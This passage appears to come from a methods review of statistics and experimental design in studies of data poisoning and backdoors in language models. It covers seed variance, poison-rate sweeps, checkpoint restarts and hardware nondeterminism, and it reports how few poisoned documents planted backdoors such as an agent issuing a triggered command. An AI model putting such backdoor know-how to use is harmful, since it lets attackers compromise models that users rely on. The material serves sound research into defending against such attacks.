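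Hu and colleagues conclude that larger models are more vulnerable. For the file-path trigger, all three 4B runs scored higher than all six runs with smaller models, which would happen by chance one time in 84. The ranges for 0.6B and 1.7B overlap, so the evidence for a difference between those two sizes is weaker. For the rare-string trigger, the 1.7B and 4B ranges overlap. The three means rise with size, but this would happen by chance one time in six. The pattern is more credible because both triggers show it.

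### One seed at lower poison rates

Hu and colleagues lowered the poisoning rate for the 4B model with the rare-string trigger to see how little poison was enough. They could run only one seed per rate. For the 0.1% point, they reused one of their three original runs, the one with the highest ASR.

| Poison rate | Poison count | ASR, main test | ASR, random position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | about 500,000 | 20.0% | 22.4% |
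| 0.01% | 50,000 | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| 0.0005% | 2,500 | 1.4% | 1.7% |

On the main test, the ASR falls by a factor of 25 when the poison rate falls by a factor of ten. The drop would be a factor of 13 if measured from the three-seed mean of 10.5%, and less than five if measured from the weakest of the three runs. The attack clearly weakens, but how steeply depends heavily on which run represents the higher poison rate.

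At the low end, the model with 2,500 poisoned documents has a higher ASR than the one with 50,000. Hu and colleagues attribute this to noise from using a single seed, which is more plausible than an attack that gets stronger with less poison. A significance test over prompts would be misleading here. In the random-position test, the ASRs correspond to 17 successful prompts at the lower rate and 4 at the higher one, which gives a p-value of about 0.007 if the prompts are treated as independent. These two models probably do differ, but that is no reason to think that 2,500 documents generally work better than 50,000.

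Further single runs with the rare-string trigger suggest that the noise can be much larger. In these runs, the team scaled the training data in proportion to model size and planted 50,000 documents in each model's data. The last row of the table shows the original 1.7B runs for comparison.

| Model size | Training tokens | Poison count | Poison rate | Runs | ASR after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
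| 0.6B | 15B | 50,000 | 0.07% | 1 | 0.6% |
| 1.7B | 40B | 50,000 | 0.025% | 1 | 20.8% |
| 4B | 100B | 50,000 | 0.01% | 1 | 0.8% |
| 1.7B | 100B | about 500,000 | 0.1% | 3 | 4.0% (0.3–9.4%) |

Of the three models with 50,000 documents, the middle-sized one has by far the highest ASR, which breaks the pattern of vulnerability rising with size. Its ASR is also more than twice that of the best original 1.7B run, which had ten times as many poisoned documents. The shorter training may have helped the backdoor survive, or this may have been a lucky seed. Two more runs in this setting would be worthwhile, because the answer affects the interpretation of both the size trend and the rate sweep.

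In the low-rate runs, even with 2,500 poisoned documents, the model sometimes issued the planted command when the trigger was present and never did so on the same tasks without it. Because the command is so specific, one run is enough to show that a backdoor can form at that rate, but not how often one would.

### When sharing seeds helps

The study did not measure whether a seed that favours the backdoor at a poisoning rate of 0.1% also favours it at 0.01%. If it does, comparing runs with the same seed removes some of the noise, and the reused 20.0% run is the right starting point for the rate sweep. If not, the average of the three seeds is a better starting point.

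The same question arises for clean and poisoned runs. With n pairs, the variance of the average difference is

(σₚ² + σ_c² − 2ρσₚσ_c)/n

Here σₚ and σ_c are the standard deviations of the poisoned and clean results across seeds, and ρ is the correlation between the two results across seeds. The table shows how many pairs are needed for a standard error of at most 0.25 percentage points, assuming both standard deviations are 1 point.

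| Correlation ρ | Variance of one difference | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 32 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 16 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 4 |

Sharing seeds therefore saves a great deal of computing, but only if the outcomes stay correlated. The single-bit experiments by Summers and Dinneen suggest that little correlation may survive in models trained from scratch. Sharing seeds is more likely to help when researchers poison only the fine-tuning data, because the runs then usually diverge less.

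Researchers can calculate the difference within each pair and use the spread of those differences, which already reflects any correlation, so they do not have to estimate ρ separately. With three pairs, an estimate of ρ would be almost useless, because it would have to exceed 0.99 to be statistically significant.

Pairing can also widen the confidence interval when there are few runs. An analysis of three paired differences uses the multiplier 4.30, while a comparison of three clean and three poisoned runs as separate groups uses 2.78, assuming that both groups vary equally. If the paired outcomes are uncorrelated, the paired interval will typically be about 50% wider than the unpaired one. Researchers should choose the analysis before they see the results, since picking the narrower interval afterwards would overstate the precision.

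In the agentic backdoor study, pairing could not have made the ASR estimate more precise, because the clean ASR is always zero. This makes σ_c zero and reduces the formula to σₚ²/n, so any additional runs should be poisoned ones.

The study's check for wider damage is different, because clean models also vary in ability. On 300 ordinary command-line tasks, the 4B models poisoned with the prose version chose the right first word of the command an average of 67.2% of the time, against 64.6% for the single clean model. Poisoning is unlikely to have caused the improvement, and the clean model's score has a standard error of about 2.8 points from the small number of tasks alone, before any variation between runs. The comparison makes a large loss of ability unlikely, but it could have missed a loss of two or three points. More clean runs and a larger set of tasks would make a loss of that size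 easier to detect.

For a fixed total number of independent runs, researchers can estimate the difference between clean and poisoned results most precisely by dividing the runs in proportion to the two groups' standard deviations. If the two groups vary equally, half of the runs should be clean.

### What changes with the seed

The spread among runs depends on what the seeds control. Van der Wal and colleagues trained Pythia language models with ten seeds at each of five sizes, and each seed changed both the starting weights and the arrangement of the training data. Their program shuffles whole documents before joining them and cutting the text into windows, so models with different seeds train on different windows as well as in a different order. This design measures the total spread but can't separate the effect of the starting weights from that of the data arrangement.

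To separate the effects of starting weights and data order, a researcher could, for example, combine five weight seeds with five data-order seeds, for 25 runs. If results differ mainly between groups of runs that share starting weights, rather than within them, the weights matter most. The two effects may not add up, though. If either one alone produces nearly as much spread as both together, as in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, varying just one would reveal most of the spread. Similar concerns arose earlier in fine-tuning. Van der Wal and colleagues cite work by Dodge and colleagues from 2020, among others, as evidence that slight changes in such random factors can change outcomes substantially.

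Van der Wal and colleagues used Cohen's kappa to measure how much models with different seeds agreed on individual answers. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. On two sets of science questions, kappa peaked at about 0.7 early in training and then settled at about 0.5. For questions with four equally popular options, a kappa of 0.5 would mean that two models choose the same answer 62.5% of the time.

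Some runs are also outliers. Two of the 50 Pythia models had unusual final accuracy and sudden jumps in their loss during training. Both were among the ten models with 410M parameters, the largest size in the set. If one in five runs is an outlier, a set of three runs will contain no outliers about half of the time, and a researcher would then underestimate how much results can vary.

The rule that the team used to find these outliers also would not work with three runs. It flags a model whose accuracy is more than two standard deviations from the mean for its size, but among three values, none can be more than about 1.15 standard deviations from their mean. The rule needs at least six runs before it can flag any model.

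### Which poisoned examples the model sees

In *PoisonForge*, Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026) varied the data rather than the starting weights. They fine-tuned open chat models on 1,000 harmless examples and ten poisoned ones, which were meant to make a model mention a chosen kind of item, such as a year or a place, whenever it did a particular writing task. The task itself was the only trigger. The attack success rate (ASR) was the share of answers to that task that mentioned the item.

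Sun and colleagues used one data seed for most of their results. For 48 settings (16 versions of the attack on each of three models), they repeated the experiment with three data seeds. The median standard error across seeds was 5.1 points, which with three runs corresponds to a standard deviation of about 8.8 points for a single run. In the most variable settings, the standard deviation was above 16 points. They suggest that in these cases the wording of the few poisoned examples matters more than the general design of the attack.

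They also report that standard deviations stayed below 7 points, but that figure is for averages over four kinds of planted item. For one design tested on Gemma-2-9B, the average ASR was 56.8% with a standard deviation of 0.8 points, but the standard deviation was 16.2 points for names and 13.0 for years. The variations in the four items happened to cancel out in the average. The average describes the design as a whole, but it would be a poor guide to how reliably the attack plants a name.

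The error bars in the team's main chart come from sampling answers three times from the same trained model, so they don't include variation between training runs. How answers are sampled seems to matter less than the choice of data. When the team switched from random sampling to always choosing the most probable token, the attack success rate changed by an average of 1.8 points per setting.

The largest effects in the study hold despite this variation. In every seed, poisoned examples that mentioned the item five times led to a higher ASR than those that mentioned it once. Smaller effects are less certain. In eight settings on another task, the team doubled the number of poisoned examples from 10 to 20, and the ASR rose in seven but fell from 19.6% to 9.0% in the eighth. If single runs on this task also have a standard deviation of about 8.8 points, two runs will often differ by 10.6 points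 without any real effect. The overall pattern is better evidence than any one setting, since the ASR would rise in at least seven of eight settings only about 3.5% of the time if doubling had no effect.

In *MetaPoison*, Huang, Geiping and colleagues (2020) separated variation caused by the poison from variation caused by training. They made subtle changes to training images so that a classifier would mislabel one chosen test image, the target. They generated six sets of 500 poisoned images for the same target, using different seeds, and trained 300 models on each set. The spread of results was almost identical for all six sets, so the variation came from training the models and not from making the poison.

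That differs from what Sun and colleagues found in their most variable settings, perhaps because chance affects the results less with 500 carefully optimised images than with ten texts. A researcher can't assume that either source of variation is negligible without testing it.

The main results in the same study come from 60 models per condition, but these are not 60 repeats of one experiment. Huang and colleagues chose ten target images and trained six models for each. Some targets were much easier to attack than others, so six models with the same target tend to succeed or fail together. If r is the correlation between the outcomes of two models with the same target, the 60 models are worth about

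60/(1 + 5r)

independent observations about the attack in general. With r = 0 this is 60, with r = 0.5 it is about 17, and with r = 1 it is only 10. Training more models per target would give a better estimate for those ten images, but only more targets would say much about new ones.

### Choosing the number of runs

If single runs have a standard deviation of 10 points, as in the 4B rare-string condition, the 95% interval for the mean extends roughly this far on each side:

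| Runs | Points on each side of the mean |
|---|---|
| 2 | 90 |
| 3 | 25 |
| 5 | 12 |
| 10 | 7 |
| 18 | 5 |

The first few extra runs help most. Going from three runs to five halves the width of the interval, while halving it again takes about eight more. This calculation is only a rough guide, because the standard deviation was estimated from just three runs, and the true value could easily be half or several times that estimate.

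Whether five or 18 runs are practical depends on the training stage that researchers poison. Pretraining one 4B model took Hu and colleagues 4.5 days on 16 H200 GPUs, or 72 GPU-days, so 18 such models would take about three and a half GPU-years. A typical fine-tuning run by Sun and colleagues, which trained a small set of added weights and left the original model unchanged, took about half an hour on one GPU, so 18 runs would take about nine GPU-hours. Training with three seeds is therefore a substantial effort in pretraining, as it was in the 72-model experiment by Souly and colleagues, but a modest one in fine-tuning.

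The number of runs needed also depends on how close the attack is to the border between success and failure. Huang and colleagues trained 72 models at each of three poison levels against one target image. They measured a score that is positive when the model classifies the image correctly and negative when it gives the planted label. All 72 clean models finished with positive scores, and nearly all the models with 5% poison finished with negative ones. With 0.5% poison, some models finished with positive scores and others with negative ones.

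A single run at the lowest or highest dose would have given the right answer. At 0.5%, a single run would have shown the attack either succeeding or failing, and either result would have been misleading. Researchers who can't repeat every condition should therefore concentrate their extra runs near the threshold, where a single run is least informative. They can locate the threshold roughly with one run per dose, then repeat the doses on both sides of it.

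When an experiment takes little computing, every condition can be repeated. Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, trained simple image classifiers on 8,000 images and used one fixed seed throughout, which makes their results easier to reproduce but gives no information about variation between runs. When they gave 5%, 10% and 20% of the clothing images wrong labels, one type of classifier lost 0.7, 0.6 and 0.2 percentage points of accuracy, respectively. Differences this small could easily be chance, even though the loss appears to shrink as the amount of poison grows. Repeating each condition with ten seeds would have needed little computing and would probably have settled whether that pattern was real.

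## Comparisons that avoid a full run for each condition

Pretraining is expensive, so researchers look for ways to compare conditions without training a new model from scratch for each one. They can restart from a checkpoint of someone else's run, put several experiments into one run, or choose at random which texts to plant and use the withheld ones as controls. Each design relies on an assumption that separate full runs would not need.

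### Restarting a released run

The open Pythia models come in eight sizes, from 70M to 12B parameters, each trained for 143,000 steps on batches of 1,024 sequences. EleutherAI, the research group behind them, published the training code, the prepared data, a checkpoint for every 1,000 steps and the optimiser states, which hold running averages of past gradients. A researcher who resumed training from the weights alone would start with empty averages, so the first updates would differ from the original ones even on clean data.

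Souly and colleagues used this release to poison the 6.9B model partway through its pretraining, restoring the weights and optimiser states and keeping the original batch size. They trained the model to switch from English to German after a trigger, a behaviour that is easy to count at any checkpoint. They would have preferred a backdoor for harmful requests, but a model without safety training continues harmful prompts anyway, so they could not have measured such a backdoor before post-training.

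One set of experiments restarted training at step 71,000, halfway through, and mixed poisoned batches with clean ones. Poison made up 10%, 25% or 50% of each poisoned batch, and these batches came at every step, every second step or every fifth step. Varying the spacing separates the effect of the poison from the effect of the clean data around it. For example, twenty poisoned batches take 20 steps if they are consecutive and 100 steps if four clean batches follow each one. For a given percentage of poison per batch, the attack success rate (ASR) depended on the number of poisoned examples seen so far and hardly at all on the clean batches in between.

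The model needed more poisoned examples to reach the same attack success rate when each poisoned batch contained a higher density of them. Souly and colleagues hypothesize that the model needs a certain number of updates that contain poison, and that packing the examples into fewer batches gives it fewer such updates.

Anyone repeating the experiment would need to resolve two discrepancies. Souly and colleagues give the length of these runs as 100 steps in one place and 300 in another. They also report poison rates between 0.1% and 5%, but with the mixtures listed above, 2% to 50% of the sequences would be poisoned.

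### Three starting points

To test whether a model that has seen more clean data is harder to poison, Souly and colleagues restarted training from steps 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000, after about 73, 149 and 298 billion tokens respectively. From each point, they trained the model on ten batches made entirely of poison.

An earlier checkpoint would normally train at a higher learning rate, so the team gave all three restarts the low rate used at step 142,000. All three reached a high attack success rate after four poisoned batches, so the earlier clean data made little difference. With each checkpoint's original learning rate, the attack needed roughly the same number of batches, but the results from the step 35,000 checkpoint were noisier.

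This tests the effect of clean data that comes before the poison. In a real attack, clean data also comes between and after the poisoned examples, where it could weaken the backdoor. The mixtures test the effect of clean data in between, but only over a few hundred steps.

To test the effect of later clean data, Souly and colleagues continued training without poison for at least 1,700 steps after the mixture experiments. The attack success rate (ASR) fell slowly. How quickly it fell depended on the mixture, but not in a simple way. One backdoor weakened faster than another at first but was the stronger of the two after 3,000 steps. With only three mixtures to compare, they sensibly draw no rule from this.

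They also trained the checkpoint from step 142,000 on five batches of poison, then on clean data for the remaining 995 steps. The ASR declined roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean steps, so each tenfold increase in clean steps lowered it by about the same amount. Extending that trend to poison from early in training would be risky, because more than 100,000 clean steps would follow it, most of them at a higher learning rate.

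### What a late restart leaves out

The design assumes that poison affects a partly trained model much as it would affect a model exposed to it from the start of training. Some evidence supports this, since the number of poisoned examples appears to be the main factor both in the restarts and in the 72 models that Souly and colleagues trained from scratch. But four batches of pure poison contain 4,096 sequences, while 250 documents were enough in the models trained from scratch. The planted behaviours also differ, so it is unclear how much of this gap comes from restarting. Restarts can therefore help identify which factors matter, even if they give a poor estimate of how much poison an attacker needs.

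Adding poison in a restart near the end of training and testing soon afterwards may make it look more durable than it would be if it were spread over the whole run. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, trained six 1B models with planted texts inserted during only one half or one quarter of pretraining. The model given the texts only in the first quarter had not memorised them by the end of training, while the one given them only in the last quarter had memorised them more than a model given them throughout. A late restart resembles the last-quarter condition, although a backdoor may fade at a different rate from a memorised passage.

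An early backdoor could also change how the model learns from later data, but a restart from step 35,000 is too late to test this. Restarts cannot measure how much results vary between full training runs, either. Souly and colleagues used three seeds for each starting point, but all the models shared the same initial weights and at least the first 35,000 steps of training. If this particular Pythia model happens to be easy to poison, all the restarted models will be too.

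### Measuring the baseline again

Souly and colleagues ran eight tests on both the original and the backdoored model, including LogiQA, the logical reasoning test on which Pythia's published score was a misleading baseline. They used the backdoored model with five poisoned batches and 995 clean steps after step 142,000.

| Test | Published score | Original, tested again | Backdoored model | Backdoored minus original, tested again |
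|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 33.1% | 32.9% | 32.6% | −0.3 |
| ARC-Easy | 68.6% | 68.5% | 68.7% | +0.2 |
| LAMBADA | 68.9% | 68.8% | 69.1% | +0.3 |
| LogiQA | 21.5% | 23.0% | 22.0% | −1.0 |
| PIQA | 76.0% | 75.8% | 75.6% | −0.2 |
| SciQ | 99.1% (as printed) | 91.1% | 91.7% | +0.6 |
| WinoGrande | 63.1% | 62.6% | 62.6% | 0.0 |
| HellaSwag | none given | 49.6% | 49.7% | +0.1 |

The published SciQ score of 99.1% is almost certainly a misprint for 91.1%. Souly and colleagues list the difference between the published and repeated SciQ scores as zero, and in every other row with a published score, the listed difference matches the two scores. Anyone who used 99.1% as the baseline would conclude that the poison had lowered the model's score on science questions by 7.4 points, when the backdoored model actually scored slightly higher than the original.

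Testing the original again does not control for the backdoored model's restart, which can change the hardware, the learning rate or the position in the data. A stricter baseline would restart the same checkpoint and train it for the same 1,000 steps without poison. The differences here are one point or less, so this baseline would hardly change the conclusion, but it would matter for a small effect. It would also take little compute, since 1,000 steps are less than 1% of the full run.

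### Ten experiments in one run

Bordt and Pawelczyk used one long run for many questions, rather than shortening each run with a restart. They conducted ten experiments during the training of a 1.5B model on 210 billion tokens, which took 15 days on eight H100 GPUs. Among other things, they added mathematics problems, answers to benchmark questions and facts about fictional entities, and they removed some texts that the original model had memorised.

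One of Bordt and Pawelczyk's ten experiments tested two backdoors, one that made the model repeat the prompt and one that made it produce gibberish. They used 0.1% of the data for the first and 0.01% for the second. Each trigger produced its behaviour in the modified model but not in the baseline, and without the trigger the modified model behaved much like the baseline. This agrees with the earlier study, which used a separate run for each attack, although Bordt and Pawelczyk tested their model only before post-training.

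Bordt and Pawelczyk used an existing model, OLMo-2-1B, as their baseline, so they did not have to train a clean one from scratch. The baseline had the same starting weights and data order as their own model, but a different learning rate at the end. The original run was planned for about 4 trillion tokens, and after 210 billion its learning rate was still close to its peak. Bordt and Pawelczyk wanted a finished model, so they followed the original schedule for 90,000 steps and then lowered the rate to zero over the last 10,000. Models usually improve during such a decline, so comparing their finished model with the original checkpoint from the same step would have mixed the effect of the learning rate with the effect of the experiments.

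They solved this by training the original checkpoint from step 90,000 further, lowering the learning rate in the same way but leaving out the experimental data. The baseline therefore required a tenth of a full run. Its final loss on held-out text was 2.6088, compared with 2.6100 for the modified model.

The two models also scored within half a point of each other on held-out benchmark questions, but this check is less independent than it appears. The questions seem to be the ones held back in the benchmark experiment, where the answers to at least 17,000 other questions from the same seven benchmarks were planted. Training on those answers could have raised the score on the held-out questions and hidden a small drop in performance elsewhere. The loss on ordinary text also hardly changed, and that measure does not have this problem.

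### When experiments can share a run

The saving depends on the experiments not affecting one another's results. Bordt and Pawelczyk define this formally. Let Yᵢ(S) be the measured outcome of experiment i in a run that includes the set of experiments S. The experiments are independent if

Yᵢ({i}) and Yᵢ({i} ∪ T) have the same distribution

for every experiment i and every set T of the other experiments. The ASR of a backdoor, for example, should have the same distribution whether the backdoor is alone in the run or shares it with any combination of the other nine experiments. If so, the average difference between a run with all the experiments and a run with none gives the effect of each experiment on its own outcome.

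The definition concerns the distribution of results over many seeds. The other nine experiments can therefore change the ASR for one particular seed, as almost any change to the data might, provided they leave that distribution unchanged. Bordt and Pawelczyk have one modified run at this size, so their ten results all depend on the same seed.

Checking the definition directly would take 1,023 different runs, one for each combination of at least one experiment, and repeats of each with new seeds. They propose a much cheaper test that uses restarts:

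1. Load a checkpoint of the original model. They used the one at step 100,000.
2. Train it for 100 steps with about 1% of the data replaced by the data of one experiment.
3. Measure the outcomes of all the experiments, not only the one whose data the model has just seen.
4. Return to the same checkpoint and repeat this for each of the other experiments, then once more with the data of all of them together.
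5. Subtract the outcomes without any experimental data, and arrange the differences in a table with one row for each restart and one column for each outcome.

If the experiments are independent, each one should change only its own outcome. The results in the row with all the data together should match those from the separate restarts.

Bordt and Pawelczyk measured the baseline variation in outcomes by training the checkpoint for 2,000 steps without any experimental data and measuring the outcomes every 100 steps. They treated a change as significant only if it was larger than the gap between the highest and lowest of these 20 measurements.

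The method was first tried on benchmarks, where interactions were expected. Training on the answers to ARC-Easy raised accuracy on ARC-Challenge by 6.2 points, so the test can detect a clear dependence. Among the experiments themselves, there was no significant effect of one on another's outcome. The result was the same with a checkpoint from step 1,000,000 and with 7B and 13B models.

This is good evidence against large and immediate interactions. It is weaker evidence against small ones, because the wide margin for noise makes false alarms unlikely but real effects easier to miss. The test also covers only 100 steps in the middle of training, so it could miss an interaction that builds up slowly or begins early. If three experiments interact only when all are present, the combined restart might show that something is wrong, but not which experiments are responsible.

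The test was unsuitable for one experiment, which removed certain memorised texts from the training data. The checkpoint had already seen those texts many times, and leaving them out for another 100 steps could not undo that.

For poisoning, the most important gap in Bordt and Pawelczyk's test is that it could not show whether learning one backdoor trigger made the model more or less sensitive to the other. The test included only the data and outcome for the backdoor that repeats the prompt. Bordt and Pawelczyk warn that experiments aimed at similar behaviours may interfere, and two backdoors in one model are an obvious case. A researcher who wants to plant several backdoors in one run should include the data and outcome for each in the test.

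### A placebo for 100 steps

The IID Replacements experiment (IID stands for "independent and identically distributed") swapped ordinary training text for more text from the same collection. Bordt and Pawelczyk took the new text from batches scheduled in the original model's training about 200,000 steps after the point where their own run ended. They scattered 422 million tokens over the whole run, added about 104 million to each tenth of it, and placed another 21 million, chosen from particular sequences, at random.

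In the main run, this experiment shared a model with the poison, but in the dependence test it ran alone in a separate restart. That restart was close to a placebo run because it started from the same checkpoint as the poisoned restart and ran for the same 100 steps with about the same share of the data replaced, but with harmless text. It did not significantly change how often the model repeated its prompt, whereas the poison did.

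The comparison supports the view that the poison's content caused the change. Its main weakness is that it lasts only 100 steps, a thousandth of the main run, and small differences between models can take time to grow.

### Choosing at random what to plant

Some questions can be answered with one model, without the second model or second restart that every comparison so far has needed. Suppose a researcher plants a random half of 1,000 invented biographies in the training data and keeps the other half out. If the finished model predicts the planted half better, differences between the biographies themselves cannot explain it, because the planted half was chosen at random.

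Wei and colleagues built the Hubble models on this principle. They trained 1B and 8B models on 100 or 500 billion tokens, with a standard and a modified version of each. They randomly assigned book passages, biographies, benchmark questions and other texts to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times in the modified data. To make sure that texts assigned zero copies did not appear at all, they also removed 7,540 documents that matched the planted texts from the data for both versions.

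They inserted each item between two documents in an existing training window and then cut the window back to its usual length, so later windows kept their places. The copies totaled 79.9 million tokens, or 0.08% of the smaller dataset.

The effect of k copies is then

average score of items with k copies − average score of items with no copies

where both averages come from the same model. The table shows how well the loss alone separated planted items from withheld ones in the 8B model trained on 500 billion tokens. Each figure is the probability that a random planted item has a lower loss than a random withheld one, so 0.5 means no detectable memorisation.

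| Copies | Passages from little-read books | Invented biographies | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.539 | 0.538 | 0.529 |
| 4 | 0.556 | 0.652 | 0.628 |
| 16 | 0.732 | 0.897 | 0.857 |
| 64 | 0.996 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 256 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

This is a dose-response curve from one run. Unlike in the DNA-model study, training time cannot explain the differences between doses, because items with different doses were spread over the same period.

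The items can be treated as separate observations here without pseudoreplication, because the number of copies varies from item to item. Adding items therefore makes the estimate more precise. The estimate still applies only to this model, and another seed might give a model that memorises more or less.

### When the controls are affected too

The comparison assumes that planting one item does not change the score of another. Wei and colleagues checked part of this by training three 1B models, each with only one group of planted texts (copyright, privacy or benchmark). Each model gave about the same results for its own texts as the model with all three groups, so the groups did not noticeably interfere with each other.

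The controls within a group were less reliable. On WinoGrande, a benchmark in which the model chooses the right word for a sentence, the modified models did worse than the standard ones on unseen questions, especially those almost identical to planted ones. On PopQA, a test of factual knowledge, the modified models did slightly better on unseen questions.

For example, suppose that the standard model answers 60% of questions correctly, while the modified model answers 75% of the planted questions and 58% of the withheld ones correctly. The difference within the modified model is 17 points, but planting raised the score on the planted questions by only 15. The other 2 points come from a lower score on the withheld questions, which serve as controls. Detecting that drop requires the standard model, so a clean run is still useful even with random assignment.

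Groups of items can also differ from the start. In their benchmark experiment, Bordt and Pawelczyk planted some answers 4, 12, 36 or 144 times early in training and then watched the effect fade. Late in the run, the effect was still significant for questions with 4 or 144 copies, but not for those with 12 or 36. They suspect that the group with four copies contained easier questions. Measuring the groups before planting anything would have shown whether it did.

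### Subtracting the starting difference

In *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024) use such earlier measurements to study how much training on a text that nobody planted improves a model's prediction of that text. The Pythia data had already been randomly shuffled, so chance decided when the model trained on each text, and a validation set contained texts that it never trained on.

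The simplest estimate compares trained and untrained texts at the same checkpoint. But the two sets may not be equally difficult, for instance because developers removed duplicates from one and not from the other. Lesci and colleagues therefore use a method from economics called difference-in-differences. If A is the average log-probability of the trained texts and B that of the untrained ones, the estimate is

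(A after − A before) − (B after − B before)

where "before" is the last checkpoint before the model meets the texts in A. Suppose that A rises from −3.10 to −2.95 and B from −3.00 to −2.90. At the later checkpoint, the trained texts still have the lower average, and a simple comparison would suggest that training on them did harm. But they improved by 0.15 while the others improved by 0.10, so the estimated effect of training on them is a gain of 0.05.

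The method assumes that both groups would have improved by the same amount without the training in question, an assumption economists call parallel trends. This can fail if one group contains a kind of text that the model is learning particularly quickly at that stage. The method also assumes that training has no effect before it happens, which is nearly guaranteed if each text appears only once.

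Lesci and colleagues applied the method to all eight Pythia sizes without training any model. They measured memorisation of about 16,300 texts at 96 checkpoints. Larger models memorised more and retained more of it, while the 70M model retained no measurable amount. By the end of the first pass through the data, the models had forgotten many of the earlier texts, and memorisation was strongest for the most recent ones.

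Checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, so each group covers about a million sequences, of which the researchers sampled 100. The result is a group average, which cannot show the effect of a single document. If a few hundred of the million sequences were poisoned documents, the sample would probably include none of them. To study poisoning this way, a researcher would need to know which documents were poisoned and measure them as a separate group.

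### Why general behaviour is harder

Memorisation suits these designs because training on a text mostly affects the model's recall of that text. Training on one person's biography does little to help a model recite another's, so the second biography can serve as a control for the first.

Poisoning is usually meant to change a model's behaviour beyond the planted texts. Suppose an attacker plants 500 texts that praise a brand, and a researcher withholds another 500 as controls. If the attack works, the model will favour the brand everywhere, so the withheld texts will become more probable too. The difference between the two sets would then measure how well the model remembers the planted wording, but the change in its preferences would cancel out. Difference-in-differences has the same problem, since it removes any change that trained and untrained texts share. Measuring what the preference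 would otherwise have been requires a model trained without the poison.

Narrow backdoors fall between these cases. A researcher could prepare 40 triggers, each with its own arbitrary output, and plant a random 20 of them. The withheld triggers would show how often the model gives a trigger's assigned output without having learned it, and one run would provide 20 attacks instead of one. But this works only if the model can tell the triggers apart. Some of the DNA models often responded to triggers with one letter changed, and in such a model the withheld triggers might set off the planted outputs.

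## Why the same seed may not give the same model at large scale

The argument from paired runs relies on the same weights and batch always giving the same update. On the chips used to train large language models, they often don't. Computers round nearly every result, and the rounding depends on the order of the calculation, which can change from one run to the next.

### From rounding to different weights

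In 32-bit arithmetic, (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1, but 100,000,000 + (−100,000,000 + 1) gives 0. Near 100 million, the 32-bit format can represent only multiples of 8, so −99,999,999 is rounded to −100,000,000 and the 1 is lost. Much of the arithmetic in training uses 16-bit formats, which are coarser. In bfloat16, one of the most common, 256 + 1 gives 256.

The total of a long sum can therefore depend on the order of the additions. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Thinking Machines took eight numbers whose exact sum is zero and added them in 10,000 random orders, which gave 102 different totals, all within 10⁻¹⁶ of zero. Errors this small are harmless in themselves, but training can magnify them until two models behave differently.

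A GPU splits a long sum among many processing cores. In one fast method, each core adds its part to a shared total as soon as it finishes, so tiny differences in timing change the order of addition. This method is rarely necessary in the forward pass, which calculates the model's predictions, and Thinking Machines got identical results from 1,000 repeats of one matrix multiplication on a GPU. Shared totals are more of a problem in the backward pass, which calculates the gradients, because fast versions of attention, the part of the model that relates tokens to one another, often use them. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a report from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, describes another case in models that send each token to only a few of their many subnetworks. Several chips may write to the same memory on another chip, and the order in which the writes arrive can change the result.

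In a large run, each chip calculates gradients for part of the batch, and the chips then add their gradients together. With two chips the order makes no difference, because a + b always equals b + a, but with three or more, rounding can make the total depend on how the additions are grouped. A researcher who restarts a released run such as Pythia's and splits each batch differently will also change that grouping.

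Results can also differ with the choice of kernel, the small GPU program that carries out one operation. Software libraries usually have several kernels for the same operation and pick one at run time to suit the size of the data. A kernel for small batches may split each sum among more cores, so the same example can give a slightly different result in a batch of a different size. Updating the library can also change which kernel it picks.

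Results also differ between types of chip. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, explain that GPUs with different numbers of cores and different memory split up the same sum differently. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, note that some chips round a × b + c once while others round it twice, and that some replace numbers extremely close to zero with zero. An NVIDIA GPU, an Apple GPU and an ordinary processor also each draw a different sequence of random numbers from the same seed.

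Failures also interrupt long runs. Donaghy and colleagues at the company Gensyn took 29.5 days to train the model Open-1B, including about 1.7 days lost to failures and other engineering problems. If a team resumes training on fewer chips after a failure, the gradients are summed in different groups, and many data loaders also change the order of the data.

Many libraries have a deterministic mode that should give the same result every time on the same machine, but researchers need to test it. *Recency Is the Wrong Axis* (2026) reports that two runs of a language model on the same inputs gave identical outputs at only 30% of positions. PyTorch's deterministic mode did not help. The cause was one library's attention kernel, and without it all positions matched.

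### Three meanings of "the same"

Researchers may call two runs the same because their inputs match, their weights match, or their results come from the same distribution. Which kind of sameness they need depends on what they are claiming about the poison.

| What matches | What this requires | Claim that needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | the same starting weights, data order and settings, apart from the poisoned slots | the researchers changed only the poison |
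| Weights, on repeating a run | the same inputs, and arithmetic that always rounds in the same way | the poison caused a small change in one particular run |
| Distribution of outcomes | no systematic difference in hardware, software or settings | the poison changes the behaviour on average |

Matching the inputs outside the poisoned slots, as in the DNA-model study, does not make the weights repeatable. With non-deterministic arithmetic, a second clean run with the same inputs would end with different weights. If h stands for the accidents of rounding in a run, a paired experiment measures

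Y(poison, s, h₁) − Y(clean, s, h₂)

The difference between a clean run and a poisoned run includes both the effect of the poison and the effect of different rounding errors. A researcher cannot separate the two effects using a single pair of runs. Over many pairs, the effects of rounding average out like any other random variation, provided that they come from the same distribution in clean and poisoned runs.

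Differences in number format can bias a comparison between clean and poisoned models. Donaghy and colleagues trained the same architecture on the same data stream with 8-bit arithmetic and with ordinary 16-bit arithmetic. After 400 billion tokens, the 8-bit model's loss was about 0.2 nats higher (a nat is the usual unit of loss), which corresponds to a perplexity about 22% higher. If all the poisoned runs used one format and all the clean runs used the other, running more seeds would not remove this gap. Researchers should therefore use the same number format throughout, and divide clean and poisoned runs evenly among machines and software versions.

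None of this matters for a long, arbitrary output that appeared only in the poison, because rounding errors could not have produced it.

### How much the hardware adds

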